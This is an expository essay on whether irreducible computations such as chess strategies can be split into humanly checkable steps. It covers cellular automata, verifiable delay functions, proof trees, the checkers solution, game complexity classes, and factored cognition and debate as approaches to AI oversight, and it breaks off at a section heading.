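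A program's search does have a natural n, the number of simulations. We could define f(n) as the move AlphaZero would choose in a given position after n simulations, and ask whether anyone can find f(800) without running the search. But if the search eventually settles on one move, a program that stores the earlier choices and repeats the final one can give any f(n) almost immediately. The definition would then count the search as reducible, even if the search took longer than the age of the universe to settle.

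A useful claim that ordinary chess has no shortcut would have to limit both the program's size and its running time. For example, it might say that no program shorter than a megabyte can find a perfect move in every position within a minute on a particular computer. Nobody has proved this or any similar claim for chess or Go. People's failure to find a shortcut is evidence that there is none, but people had also failed to find one for Nim before its simple winning rule was discovered.

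### Predicting an automaton without the details

Someone who doesn't need to know every cell may still be able to predict an irreducible automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse-grained descriptions, which drop detail and keep some large-scale facts. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block a symbol, for example 1 if all its cells are black and 0 otherwise. Then they ran the automaton for N steps. The description works if the new symbol of a block always depends only on the old symbols of that block and its two neighbors:

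P(f_N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)).

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neighboring blocks, P turns a block into its symbol, f_N gives the middle block after N steps, and g is the rule for the symbols. The equation must hold for every combination of blocks, so the coarse description is always correct about what it covers.

Rule 146 produces rows that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and marked a block 1 only if all three cells were black. If each 1 is treated as a black cell, the marks follow rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbors are black. Suppose three neighboring blocks are all black, with white cells on either side. Under rule 146, this stretch of nine black cells loses one cell at each end per step, so after three steps only the middle block is still all black. Rule 128 gives the same result in one step, but it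 can't be used to predict the irregular pattern around the stretch.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. Rule 154 and its variants produce simple, repetitive behavior, so the lack of a known coarse description is not a sign of irreducibility.

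The failures may also be due to a lack of computing power. There are 2^(2^N) ways to assign two symbols to blocks of N cells, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could try them all only up to N = 4. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven by abandoning an assignment as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found 56 new cases in which one elementary rule gives a coarse description of another, all with blocks of five or six cells. It is an open question how to prove that no more remain.

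Rule 110 is universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld call it the only elementary automaton proven to be irreducible. But their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, treats irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about the automaton's long-run behavior. Zwirn and Delahaye use a stricter definition and still consider rule 110 only a candidate for irreducibility.

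Rule 110 has a coarse description whose predictions are always right but give us almost no information. The rule never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. If we mark each block of five cells with 1 when it shows this pattern and 0 otherwise, every mark is 0 after the first coarse step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 colors. Its designers, Albert and Culik, had left part of the rule unspecified, so Israeli and Goldenfeld had cells keep their current color in those cases. By grouping cells into blocks of two, they got a description with four symbols that never change. This description tracks three types of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them. A universal automaton can therefore have features that are easy to predict, although in this case those features stay the same.

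Finzi and colleagues observed a related trade-off in networks trained to predict rule 54 over 64 steps. Networks that had to give the final row directly stored more structure as their compute grew, probably because they were learning how larger patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, networks that wrote out every fourth row up to the last suddenly did better and had a much shorter description. They had probably learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. An observer without enough compute to run a simple process may therefore need a longer description of it.

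### Knowing who is winning without knowing the move

The obvious coarse description of a game position is its result under perfect play. This result stays the same as long as neither player makes a mistake, just as the four symbols in Albert and Culik's automaton stay the same.

But in the automata, a person can read off a block's symbol by looking at a few cells, whereas nobody can tell the result of a chess position in general without searching. Anyone who could do this for every position could play perfectly by comparing the results after each of the 30 or so legal moves. So if perfect moves are hard to find, the result must also be hard to determine, at least in some positions. Finding only the result instead of the exact move reduces the work needed to handle every position by at most a factor of about 30, though the reduction can be much larger in a single position, as Shannon's argument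 about chess with passing shows.

In chess, material is much easier to assess than the outcome. Anyone can see that White is a queen ahead, but two positions with the same pieces can have opposite results, and a forced mate can begin with a queen sacrifice. A description based on material is therefore right only most of the time, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only descriptions that never fail.

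Games also differ from automata because players have choices. A row of cells has exactly one successor, while a chess position has about 30. A coarse description that works for a game therefore has to allow for every possible reply, as the nim-sum does in Nim. For chess as a whole, nobody knows a property that is as reliable and easy to check.

### A slow computation with a quick check

An answer that has no shortcut may still have a short check. Verifiable delay functions, for example, are designed to take a long time to compute, even for someone with many processors, while letting anyone check the result quickly.

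The best-known construction uses repeated squaring. We start with a number x, square it, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N. We then square that remainder and repeat, for T squarings in total. Each squaring uses the previous result, so extra processors can't start on later ones early. With x = 2, N = 35 and T = 3, we get 4, then 16, then 256, which leaves a remainder of 11.

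The cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski found a short proof for such results. Three squarings raise x to the power 2³ = 8. After the prover has claimed the result 11, the checker picks a random prime, say 3. Dividing 8 by 3 gives a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 2. The prover sends x² = 4, using the quotient as the exponent. The checker works out the remainder independently and calculates

4³ · 2² = 64 · 4 = 256,

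which again leaves 11 when divided by 35. This works because 2⁸ = (2²)³ · 2².

With three squarings, the check saves no work. But with a billion squarings, the prover still sends only one number smaller than N, and the checker can find the remainder of 2^T with about 30 squarings. The other powers have exponents no larger than the prime, so with a 256-bit prime the entire check takes fewer than a thousand multiplications.

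Both the delay and the proof depend on nobody knowing the order of the group, which determines when the powers of a number start to repeat. For N = 35, it is easy to find that the powers of 2 repeat every 12 multiplications, so only the exponent's remainder on division by 12 matters. For a million squarings, this remainder is 4, and the result is 2⁴ = 16. A cheat can use the same knowledge to forge a proof. If the checker picks the prime 5, the false claim that three squarings of 2 give 1 passes the check with 22 as the proof, because 22⁵ · 2³ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 35.

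Real systems can use an N that is the product of two large secret primes, so that finding the order is as hard as factoring N. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who can't factor N. The proof also relies on a cheat being unable to compute certain roots modulo N. Even then, there is a tiny chance that the checker will accept a false result. The example therefore refutes the inference only if these widely held assumptions are true.

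A check that is quick for a computer can also take a person far too long. If N has 2,048 bits, it has 617 decimal digits, and multiplying two numbers of that length by hand takes about 380,000 single-digit multiplications. A person who did one single-digit multiplication per second for eight hours a day would need about 28 years to multiply 768 pairs of 617-digit numbers, not counting the divisions by N.

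Repeated squaring has an algebraic structure that a chess search lacks, so we can't apply Wesolowski's method directly to a chess program. If a strategy is computationally irreducible, finding its moves takes some minimum time, but the computation may still have steps we can check, and there may still be a short check of the answer.

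## Splitting a computation into steps a person can check

A computation without a shortcut still consists of steps, and there is usually more than one way to choose them. We can compare these choices, called factorisations, by drawing each one as a graph. Each node is one step, for example the claim that −7 is the lowest of three scores, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the second claim relies on the first. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim in a loop would rely on itself. Each step must also be within the checker's limits: at most *k* arrows lead into its node, the claims it relies on contain at most *b* symbols, and the checker needs at most *t* seconds to confirm that its claim follows from them.

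The size of the graph is its number of nodes, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of nodes on the longest path, which limits how fast a team of any size could compute the result. Its width is the number of nodes in the fullest layer when every node is placed in the earliest possible layer after the claims it relies on.

In Shannon's small example, three steps find the lowest score after each of White's moves, and a fourth picks the highest of +1, −7 and −6, so the graph has size 4, depth 2 and width 3. With 30 legal moves, the last step would involve 30 numbers, which may be too many, but we can replace it with 29 comparisons of two numbers. If the checker goes down the list and remembers the best score so far, these comparisons have depth 29 and width 1. If the checker compares the scores in pairs, then the higher scores from each pair, and so on, as in a knockout tournament,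 the depth falls to 5 and the width rises to 15, but the size is still 29.

### Every program has a factorisation

Computer chips consist of logic gates. A NAND gate, for instance, takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Enough NAND gates can compute any function from bits to bits. We can turn a program's run into a graph by drawing the chip's gates once for each clock tick and connecting each copy to the next. Every node then has two arrows leading into it, and a checker can confirm its output from a four-line table.

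The same construction works for a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. We write the tape out as a new row after each transition and mark the head's internal state in the cell it occupies. Each entry depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above, as in an elementary cellular automaton. A run of T transitions visits at most T + 1 cells, so the table has at most about T² entries, most of which repeat the entry above.

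The literal answer to the question is therefore yes. Any strategy that a program can carry out can be split into steps that a person can each check at a glance, even if the strategy is incompressible or computationally irreducible.

Irreducibility does limit how small the graph can be. A list of gates is a description of the strategy, so an incompressible strategy needs many gates. In the coin-tossed table of 1,000 moves, ten bits are enough to name a position. Listing fifty gates means naming two inputs for each, which takes about 590 bits in total. Even with short instructions for reading the list, that is well under 990 bits, so fifty gates can't reproduce the table. Resistance in time has a similar effect, because anyone who could quickly write down a much smaller graph that computes the answer would have a faster method of finding it.

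### How long the checking takes

Suppose a chess network stores 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each layer computes new numbers for each square from the numbers on that square and its eight neighbors. One layer takes 64 × 9 × 256 × 256 multiplications, or about 38 million, and 27 layers take about a billion. A person who checked one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 32 years to check the score of a single position. If AlphaZero's network were this size, checking the 4.8 million positions it could search in a minute would take about 150 million years. Checking individual gates would take hundreds of times longer, because multiplying even two eight-bit numbers takes several hundred gates.

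More checkers would help, because once the whole trace is written down, people can check its steps in any order. Each person only has to confirm that one output follows from its stated inputs. A billion people could check the billion multiplications in a second, but each would see only two numbers and their product.

### Errors and voting

People also make mistakes. If a checker judges each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time, the probability of judging all of 10,000 steps correctly is

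0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005.

The checker makes ten mistakes on average. To have a 90 percent chance of making none, they would need to average no more than one mistake in about 95,000 steps.

The figure is more alarming for someone doing a calculation than for someone checking it. A person who computes 10,000 steps carries each mistake into later steps, so the final answer is probably wrong. A person who checks a correct trace also makes about ten mistakes, but all of them are false alarms, and a second look will clear up most of them. If one step in the trace is wrong, the checker will miss it only one time in a thousand. This assumes that the wrong step is as easy to judge as the others, which it may not be, especially if whoever wrote the trace wanted to hide the error.

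If three people judge every step independently and the majority decides, the error rate per step falls from one in a thousand to about three in a million. The chance of getting all 10,000 steps right rises to 97 percent, but the checking takes three times as much work.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied a stricter rule to a language model, a network trained to continue text. They put the same question to the model repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The probability of getting all *s* steps right is then

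(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95 percent chance of getting a million steps right, a lead of 3 is enough if each vote is right 99.9 percent of the time. At 90 percent the lead has to be 8, and at 60 percent it has to be 42. No lead is enough if the wrong answer is as likely as the right one.

Voting works best on small steps. If the model answers many steps at once, two answers match only if they agree on every step, and long answers rarely get every step right. With the same reliability of 99.9 percent, dividing the million steps into blocks of 10,000 and voting on each block would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting on each step.

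### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. When they had to write out the whole solution, the leading language models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

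Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each vote on each move. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The program discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. A move needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, and the system made every move correctly.

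The errors weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was higher, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. Likewise, a vote among three club players won't reveal a defensive move they all overlook.

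The million moves also have a shortcut, so the experiment doesn't test an irreducible strategy. If a move's number ends in no zeros when written in binary, the smallest disk moves; if it ends in one zero, the second smallest moves, and so on. In binary, 479,806 ends in one zero, so that move is of the second smallest disk. A person could also check the finished solution directly, but at ten seconds a move and eight hours a day, this would take a year.

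### Machines that do not split further

Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance what a single step was. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states, in which each input moves the machine to a new state that depends only on the input and the current state. There is a theorem about which parts of these machines are irreducible.

In 1962 the mathematicians Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes announced that a cascade of simple components can imitate any finite automaton. Each component of a cascade can use the input and the states of the components before it, but not the states of those after it.

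A counter modulo 4, which runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0, splits in this way:

| Count | Twos digit | Ones digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

In binary counting, the ones digit changes at every step, so it is a counter modulo 2. The twos digit is also a counter modulo 2, but it changes only when the ones digit goes from 1 back to 0 and sends a carry. The ones digit doesn't depend on the twos digit. The nim-sum also uses a counter modulo 2 for each column, but there are no carries, so a player can work out each column separately.

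Krohn and Rhodes needed only two kinds of component. The first is a flip-flop, which stores one bit that an input can set to 0, set to 1 or leave alone. The second is built on a simple group. Here, a group is a set of reversible moves in which any two moves in sequence equal another move in the set. For the counter modulo 4, the moves are to add 0, 1, 2 or 3. Recording only whether each move is odd or even gives a smaller group that still combines correctly, since two odd moves make an even one. A simple group can't be summarized this way, except trivially, by treating all moves as the same.

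One machine that isn't a counter is a row of five cards with two allowed moves. The first move shifts the first card to the end of the row, and the second shifts it to third place. Repeating these moves in various orders produces 60 different rearrangements, which form a simple group called A5. Any cascade that imitates this machine must have a component that contains A5. Following only one card gives a smaller machine, since the card has just five possible places. But the moves permute these five places in the same 60 ways, so the smaller machine is no simpler in the sense of the theorem.

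An irreducible part in this sense can be very easy to understand. A child can check any move in the card machine by looking at five cards, and the complete rules fit into one sentence. A machine that does split may have components that mean nothing to a person, since they need not correspond to chess features such as king safety or pawn structure. The cascade also usually needs more states than the original machine. A chess computer has finite memory, so the theorem applies to it, but it has far too many states for anyone to work out the cascade.

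### Steps that mean something

Nim also shows that a correct factorisation can fail to explain anything. Adding two binary digits without carrying takes four NAND gates, so 24 gates compute the nim-sum of heaps of 3, 5 and 7. A person can check every gate in a few minutes and confirm that the result is 001. But three out of every four gates compute bits that mean nothing to a player. If the person instead adds each column of binary digits without carrying, each result helps show who can win and which heaps to reduce.

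We can therefore add to the definition that the checker must understand every claim in the graph well enough to explain how the game would differ if the claim were false. A checker can do this for "the twos column is even" but usually not for "gate 17 outputs 1".

With this condition, the construction from logic gates no longer settles the question. Meyerson and colleagues raise the same problem for language models, whose work can always be divided into primitive operations on a processor. They hope that many tasks can also be divided into higher-level steps that can be described in words, but consider it an open question which tasks cannot be.

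### Consulting copies of oneself

Factored cognition is the study of whether people can do complex intellectual tasks when each person sees only a small part. Its best-known idealisation is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a question. They can ask copies of themselves sub-questions, and each copy also has an hour and can consult further copies. If everyone asks two sub-questions and the tree has 100 layers, it contains about 10^30 people. Nobody could assemble that many people, but AI systems trained to imitate the copies might approximate the tree.

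One hypothesis about factored cognition is that HCH can answer every question correctly, which requires the people in the tree to find good sub-questions themselves. Another is that every correct answer has some tree of explanations whose final claims a judge can verify. In debate, two machine opponents argue and the judge checks only the disputed point. The second hypothesis is the one that matters for debate because the opponents supply the explanations.

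Suppose a claim has a million possible explanations, of which one is easy to verify and the rest are practically impossible to verify. A person who has time to try a hundred of them at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the easy one, so HCH will probably miss it. Similarly, many chess players can confirm a mate that begins with a queen sacrifice once somebody shows it to them, but would never have asked whether the sacrifice works.

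We need only the second hypothesis to explain a move that a program has already chosen, as long as someone or something can supply the explanation. The checker doesn't have to find the explanation.

Both hypotheses depend on a step that nobody can divide. An explanation of a claim *s* can be written as a list of claims s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, together with the claim that these imply *s*. If any of these claims, including the one about implication, is too hard to check, the checker can ask for an explanation of it. This division has to stop eventually. In a debate, it stops at one statement that the judge must assess unaided. In HCH, each person has to combine the answers they receive into an answer to their own question. These steps are indivisible by definition, since otherwise the division would have continued.

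In a network of gates, the smallest step is reading a four-line table. A step in a meaningful explanation can be much harder to check. Suppose someone claims that White is winning a chess game because Black's knight is trapped and White's passed pawn will become a queen. A checker can test the knight's escape squares and count the moves the pawn needs. But these two facts imply a win only if nothing else on the board interferes, such as an attack on White's king, so the checker also has to notice anything relevant that the explanation leaves out.

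### Tests of stepwise judgment

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes to undermine each step. Each judge saw a claim and the evidence directly below it in the argument, but not the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

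Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. When the quotes supported the main claim directly, without subclaims, accuracy was 65 percent.

These figures are probably too favorable. Ought chose the rule for combining the judgments after seeing the results, and chose it separately for each type of argument. The best rule for arguments with subclaims practically let the most sceptical judge decide. Two other rules gave accuracies of 59 and 55 percent, while rejecting every claim would have given 51 percent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment also didn't show that the extra layer of subclaims made a difference.

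False claims usually got through because judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. For example, one expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted phrases from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, partly by mentioning that one of them had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered across the review, and no short quote refuted the claim. Ought analysed nine false claims that passed under one of the rules and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. The trapped knight and the passed pawn present the same difficulty.

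In a separate experiment, the same organisation had people solve a programming problem in relay, each working for a few minutes and then passing their notes to the next person. By one participant's account, people spent most of their time catching up and repeated each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the problem alone. The task was to find a solution, so the result is more relevant to HCH than to checking.

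Early language models also did better when they worked in steps. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) · 7) · 6. The model either answered directly or wrote out each stage of the calculation:

| Levels of nesting | Accuracy in steps | Accuracy of direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

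Adding blank space before the answer gave the model more computation but no intermediate results, and it didn't help, so the gain came from the steps themselves. But the steps became less reliable as the problems grew. About a third were wrong with one level of nesting, and about four fifths with three levels. Each line had to repeat what remained of the expression, so a deeper problem made every step longer. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

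EleutherAI also tried word problems with five possible answers. GPT-3 scored between 21 and 22 percent, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing, even when its examples included worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that the solutions left out the hard part. A solution might multiply a speed by a time without mentioning that this gives a distance, and a model that doesn't know when to use this relation can't learn that from the multiplication.

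The Hanoi experiment avoided this problem by including the strategy in every question. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces a plan, from execution, which follows it, and they tested only execution. In preliminary work, they also had models divide a task in two, vote on the proposed divisions and combine the results. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. But people already have a written method for this, so success wouldn't show that the system can divide a problem that nobody knows how to divide.

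### Concepts that take years to learn

A more basic objection is that some judgments require concepts that people acquire only through long study. After years of looking at similar positions, a chess grandmaster may see at once that a position is lost. A person who has an hour and a written question can't acquire this ability, and neither can any of their copies. Even if one copy did learn something useful, it could pass on only what fits into its written answer.

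Many short efforts to understand something may not add up to one long train of thought, as a toy model with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each answered question increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage, because people who understand more ask better questions. Someone who asks 20 questions and gains 10 percent from each ends up with about 7 times their initial understanding. Someone who asks 1,000 questions and gains only 1 percent from each ends up with about 21,000 times their initial understanding.

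When a team designs something complicated, the best way to fix one component may be to change another, and only a person who understands both will think of it. Similarly, in chess, whether to trade rooks may depend on a pawn on the other side of the board, so someone who considers only the rooks may not know that the pawn matters.

One reply is that checkers need much less than discoverers. A proof about linear operators on a seven-dimensional space can include the line

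λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

Anyone with school algebra can check it without knowing what an operator is. In principle, mathematicians can write a whole proof in a formal system with a few fixed rules, so that every step is this easy to check. Someone who has learned the rules can then check proofs in fields they have never studied.

But this reply concerns correctness, not understanding. Someone who has checked every line of a formal proof may still be unable to say what the theorem means, let alone apply its ideas to a new problem.

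Another reply is that even if ordinary organisations work badly, a tree of 10^30 people who share the same aims and habits of thought might manage things that no company could. In one sense it could, because if each person acted as a single NAND gate, the tree could run any program that fits into it. It could run a chess program without anyone in the tree needing to know that the program was playing chess.

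The remaining option is to choose a more skilled checker. A player with years of training can confirm more in a single step, so the factorisation can be shorter and its steps more meaningful. But if a program's play depends on concepts that no human has yet formed, even the best player in the world would have to learn them before judging the steps.

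## Checking that a move wins without reading the whole proof

Someone checking whether a move wins can ignore how the program found it. Suppose a chess program plays a move for White that is meant to start a forced mate in five. White makes five moves and Black makes four. If every turn offers 35 legal moves, the full game tree contains 35^9 lines of play, or about 8 × 10^13. A proof that the mate is forced needs only about 1.5 million of them.

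### Proof trees

The proof can be this small because White needs only one good move at each turn. Black can play anything, so the proof must answer every legal reply. A tree with one move for the winner and every reply for the loser is a proof tree. Only Black's choices multiply the number of its lines:

| Claim | Lines in the proof tree | Lines in the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 35 |
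| Mate in 2 | 35 | 42,875 |
| Mate in 3 | 1,225 | about 53 million |
| Mate in 4 | 42,875 | about 64 billion |
| Mate in 5 | 1,500,625 | about 79 trillion |

To check the tree, a person confirms at each of Black's turns that the list of replies is complete, and at the end of each line that Black is in checkmate. A club player can do any of these steps, but at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, checking 1.5 million lines takes about 17 months. Real mates are often easier to check because White keeps giving check, which leaves Black few legal replies. If Black has three replies each time, there are only 81 lines, which take less than 15 minutes to check.

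The checker can't safely skip any line. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) defines the same kind of tree for any argument between a prover and a refuter. If the prover's claim is true, there is a tree in which the prover wins every branch. If it is false, every tree has at least one branch the prover doesn't win, but there may be only one. So a person who has read all but one of the 1.5 million lines may have missed the only defence.

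A proof tree is also a strategy that White can follow against any defence, but it gives no help after a White move outside the tree. Proving that a result is the best obtainable takes more than a strategy for achieving it. If perfect play leads to a draw, a player needs to know how to avoid losing, while a checker also needs evidence that the opponent can avoid losing. For Connect Four, *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) counts the positions in the solution separately from the extra ones needed to verify it.

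### How a team proved that checkers is a draw

Checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, has a complete proof of this kind. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play from the usual starting position leads to a draw. Their solution is "weak", the middle of three levels they distinguish. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the start, a weak one adds a strategy for reaching it, and a strong one gives the result of every position that can arise.

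The team worked from both ends of the game. One program built a database of results, starting with all positions that have a single piece, then using those results to work out the positions with two pieces, and so on up to ten. Other programs searched forwards from the start until every line reached a position in the database.

| Part of the work | Positions |
|---|---|
| All positions in checkers | 5 × 10^20 |
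| Database of positions with up to ten pieces | 3.9 × 10^13 |
| Forward search, rough total | 10^14 |
| Stored top of the proof tree | about 10^7 |
| Stored positions that the final proof needs | 3.3 million |

Black moves first in checkers. To show that Black can't win by opening from square 12 to square 16, the team needed only one good answer for White. They chose 24 to 19 and then had to consider all seven of Black's possible replies. Another White answer, 23 to 19, would have left them with a single position to solve. But human analysts thought this position was winning for Black, and a preliminary analysis supported this view.

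A person could read the 3.3 million stored positions in about three years, at ten seconds each and eight hours a day. That wouldn't check the proof, because each stored position stands for a further search of roughly ten million positions. Looking at all 10^14 positions for one second each would take more than nine million years at the same eight hours a day. The team didn't save the further searches, which would have taken up many tens of terabytes, so when a user reaches the end of a stored line, the program searches again for about two minutes.

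Believing the result therefore requires trusting the programs. The team checked its data for consistency and had others independently verify some of the computations. Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that the result was a computational proof and certainly not a formal mathematical one. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a wrong result 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result. This is plausible for an isolated copying error, but less reassuring for a programming mistake that affects many positions in the same way.

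### A proof that people can mostly read

A game of similar size can have a much shorter proof. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (Mhalla and Prost, 2013) analyzes chess on a five-by-five board, which has about 9 × 10^18 legal positions. It gives a tree of moves for each player that guarantees at least a draw. The two trees fill a few pages, and Mhalla and Prost say a human can check the whole proof.

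A few pages are enough because one sentence can replace a very large part of a tree. In one line, for example, the pawns block each other completely, so White can move the king back and forth between two squares and Black can't break through. Nobody has to list the sequences of moves that could follow, because the same few facts about the pawns cover all of them. This step also makes sense to a chess player.

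Many other lines rest on computer searches. In one, White advances a pawn, Black replies, and White captures a pawn. Mhalla and Prost report that their program can then force mate in at most 47 moves, which no reader can confirm in their head. They argue that White only needs a draw, and that a person can easily see how to avoid losing such a position. A strong player may well agree, but then the step relies on the player's judgment instead of a complete list of replies. The program also sometimes misjudged completely equal positions, rating one side ahead by the equivalent of six pawns.

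### Boards of any size

Chess, Go and checkers have no quick rule like the nim-sum that finds the winner in any position on a board of any size. In 1981, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete for a version of chess in which each side keeps one king but has more of the other pieces on larger boards. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984, according to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018).

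EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. A problem in this class is complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. Here, the translation turns any such problem into a position on a large board, with White winning exactly when the answer is yes. Since some problems in the class provably take exponential time, so does finding the winner. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, note that such results are among the few true lower bounds in complexity theory. For most hard problems, we only suspect that no fast method exists.

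These proofs show that large boards are hard because some of their positions can simulate any computation that finishes in exponential time. The proofs don't rely on the number of possible moves, which doesn't by itself make a game hard, as Fraenkel also points out.

The theorems show that no rule for chess stays fast on all boards, but they don't directly rule out short certificates. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. If every won position had such a certificate, finding the winner would be in NP. A computer can translate every other problem in EXPTIME into a position, so those problems would be in NP too, and the two classes would be the same. Hardly anybody expects this, but nobody has proved that the classes differ.

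The rule against endless games makes a surprising difference. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete*, review the known results for chess and checkers, to which we can add what short certificates would imply:

| Rule against endless play | Finding the winner | If all won positions had short certificates |
|---|---|---|
| None | EXPTIME-complete | NP would equal EXPTIME |
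| Draw after a limited number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete | NP would equal PSPACE |
| No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete | Contradiction |

PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A program can search a game of limited length within this memory because it only has to remember the line it is currently examining. If no position may occur twice, the program must also remember the game's whole history, which can be exponentially long. For some games, this rule makes finding the winner one of the hardest problems in EXPSPACE, the class that allows exponential memory, and those problems provably need that much. A computer can solve any problem in NP with little memory by trying the possible certificates one after another in the same space, so some won positions under this rule have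 no short certificate.

For Go, the 1983 result assumes Japanese rules, which don't forbid every repetition. Chinese rules do, and nobody has determined how hard Go is under them when the input is just a position. Bläser and Czerner proved that this version is EXPSPACE-complete if the input also includes a circuit that recognises every earlier position in the game.

The theorems don't settle ordinary eight-by-eight chess, because they only describe how the work grows with the board. They also concern the hardest positions, which may never come up in play. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein suspected that players would struggle to reach the positions in their proof from any reasonable starting position. Checkers is provably hard when the board can be any size, yet Schaeffer's team proved that the usual game is a draw. Demaine and Hearn list the result from a natural starting position on larger boards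 as an open problem, so even there the answer might be simple.

### Proving that a strategy exists without finding it

The board game Hex is PSPACE-complete if play can start from any position, but a person can learn who wins from an empty board in a couple of minutes. Hex uses a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Two players take turns filling an empty hexagon with their color, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. Demaine and Hearn present his argument, which has four steps:

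1. A full board always contains a winning path for exactly one player. There are no draws, so one of the players has a winning strategy.
2. Suppose it is the second player. The first player then fills any hexagon, ignores it from now on, and follows the second player's winning strategy.
3. If that strategy calls for the hexagon that is already filled, the first player fills any other one and ignores that instead. An extra hexagon of one's own color never does harm.
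4. The first player therefore wins as well. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

Strategy stealing proves that the first player can win Hex on a board of any size, but it doesn't identify a winning opening or any good move after it. This ultra-weak solution is the only one we have for large boards. Shannon's argument about chess with passing has the same form.

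The proof is much shorter than any proof tree because it doesn't go through particular lines of play. A checker is most likely to go wrong on the claim that a full board has exactly one winner, which looks obvious on a drawing but needs its own proof. A person who accepts this claim without proof has checked only that the other steps follow from it.

### Letting an opponent choose the line

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which has won. In a game like chess, this can let the judge check a single line of play instead of the whole proof tree.

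Suppose Alice claims that White can force mate in five, and Bob denies it. Alice plays White's first move, Bob chooses Black's reply, and they continue until Black is checkmated or White has made five moves. The judge follows at most nine moves instead of 1.5 million lines. If the claim is true, Alice can mate against any defence. If it is false, Bob has a reply at each turn that prevents the mate. When both play well, the final position shows who was right.

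The nine moves alone don't prove that White wins, because Black might have had a better reply. They are evidence only if Bob would have found a better reply had there been one. A checker who reads the whole proof tree doesn't have to trust anyone. A debate saves the checker nearly all of that reading, but the checker has to trust that the opponents are capable and want to win.

### Cross-examining a computation

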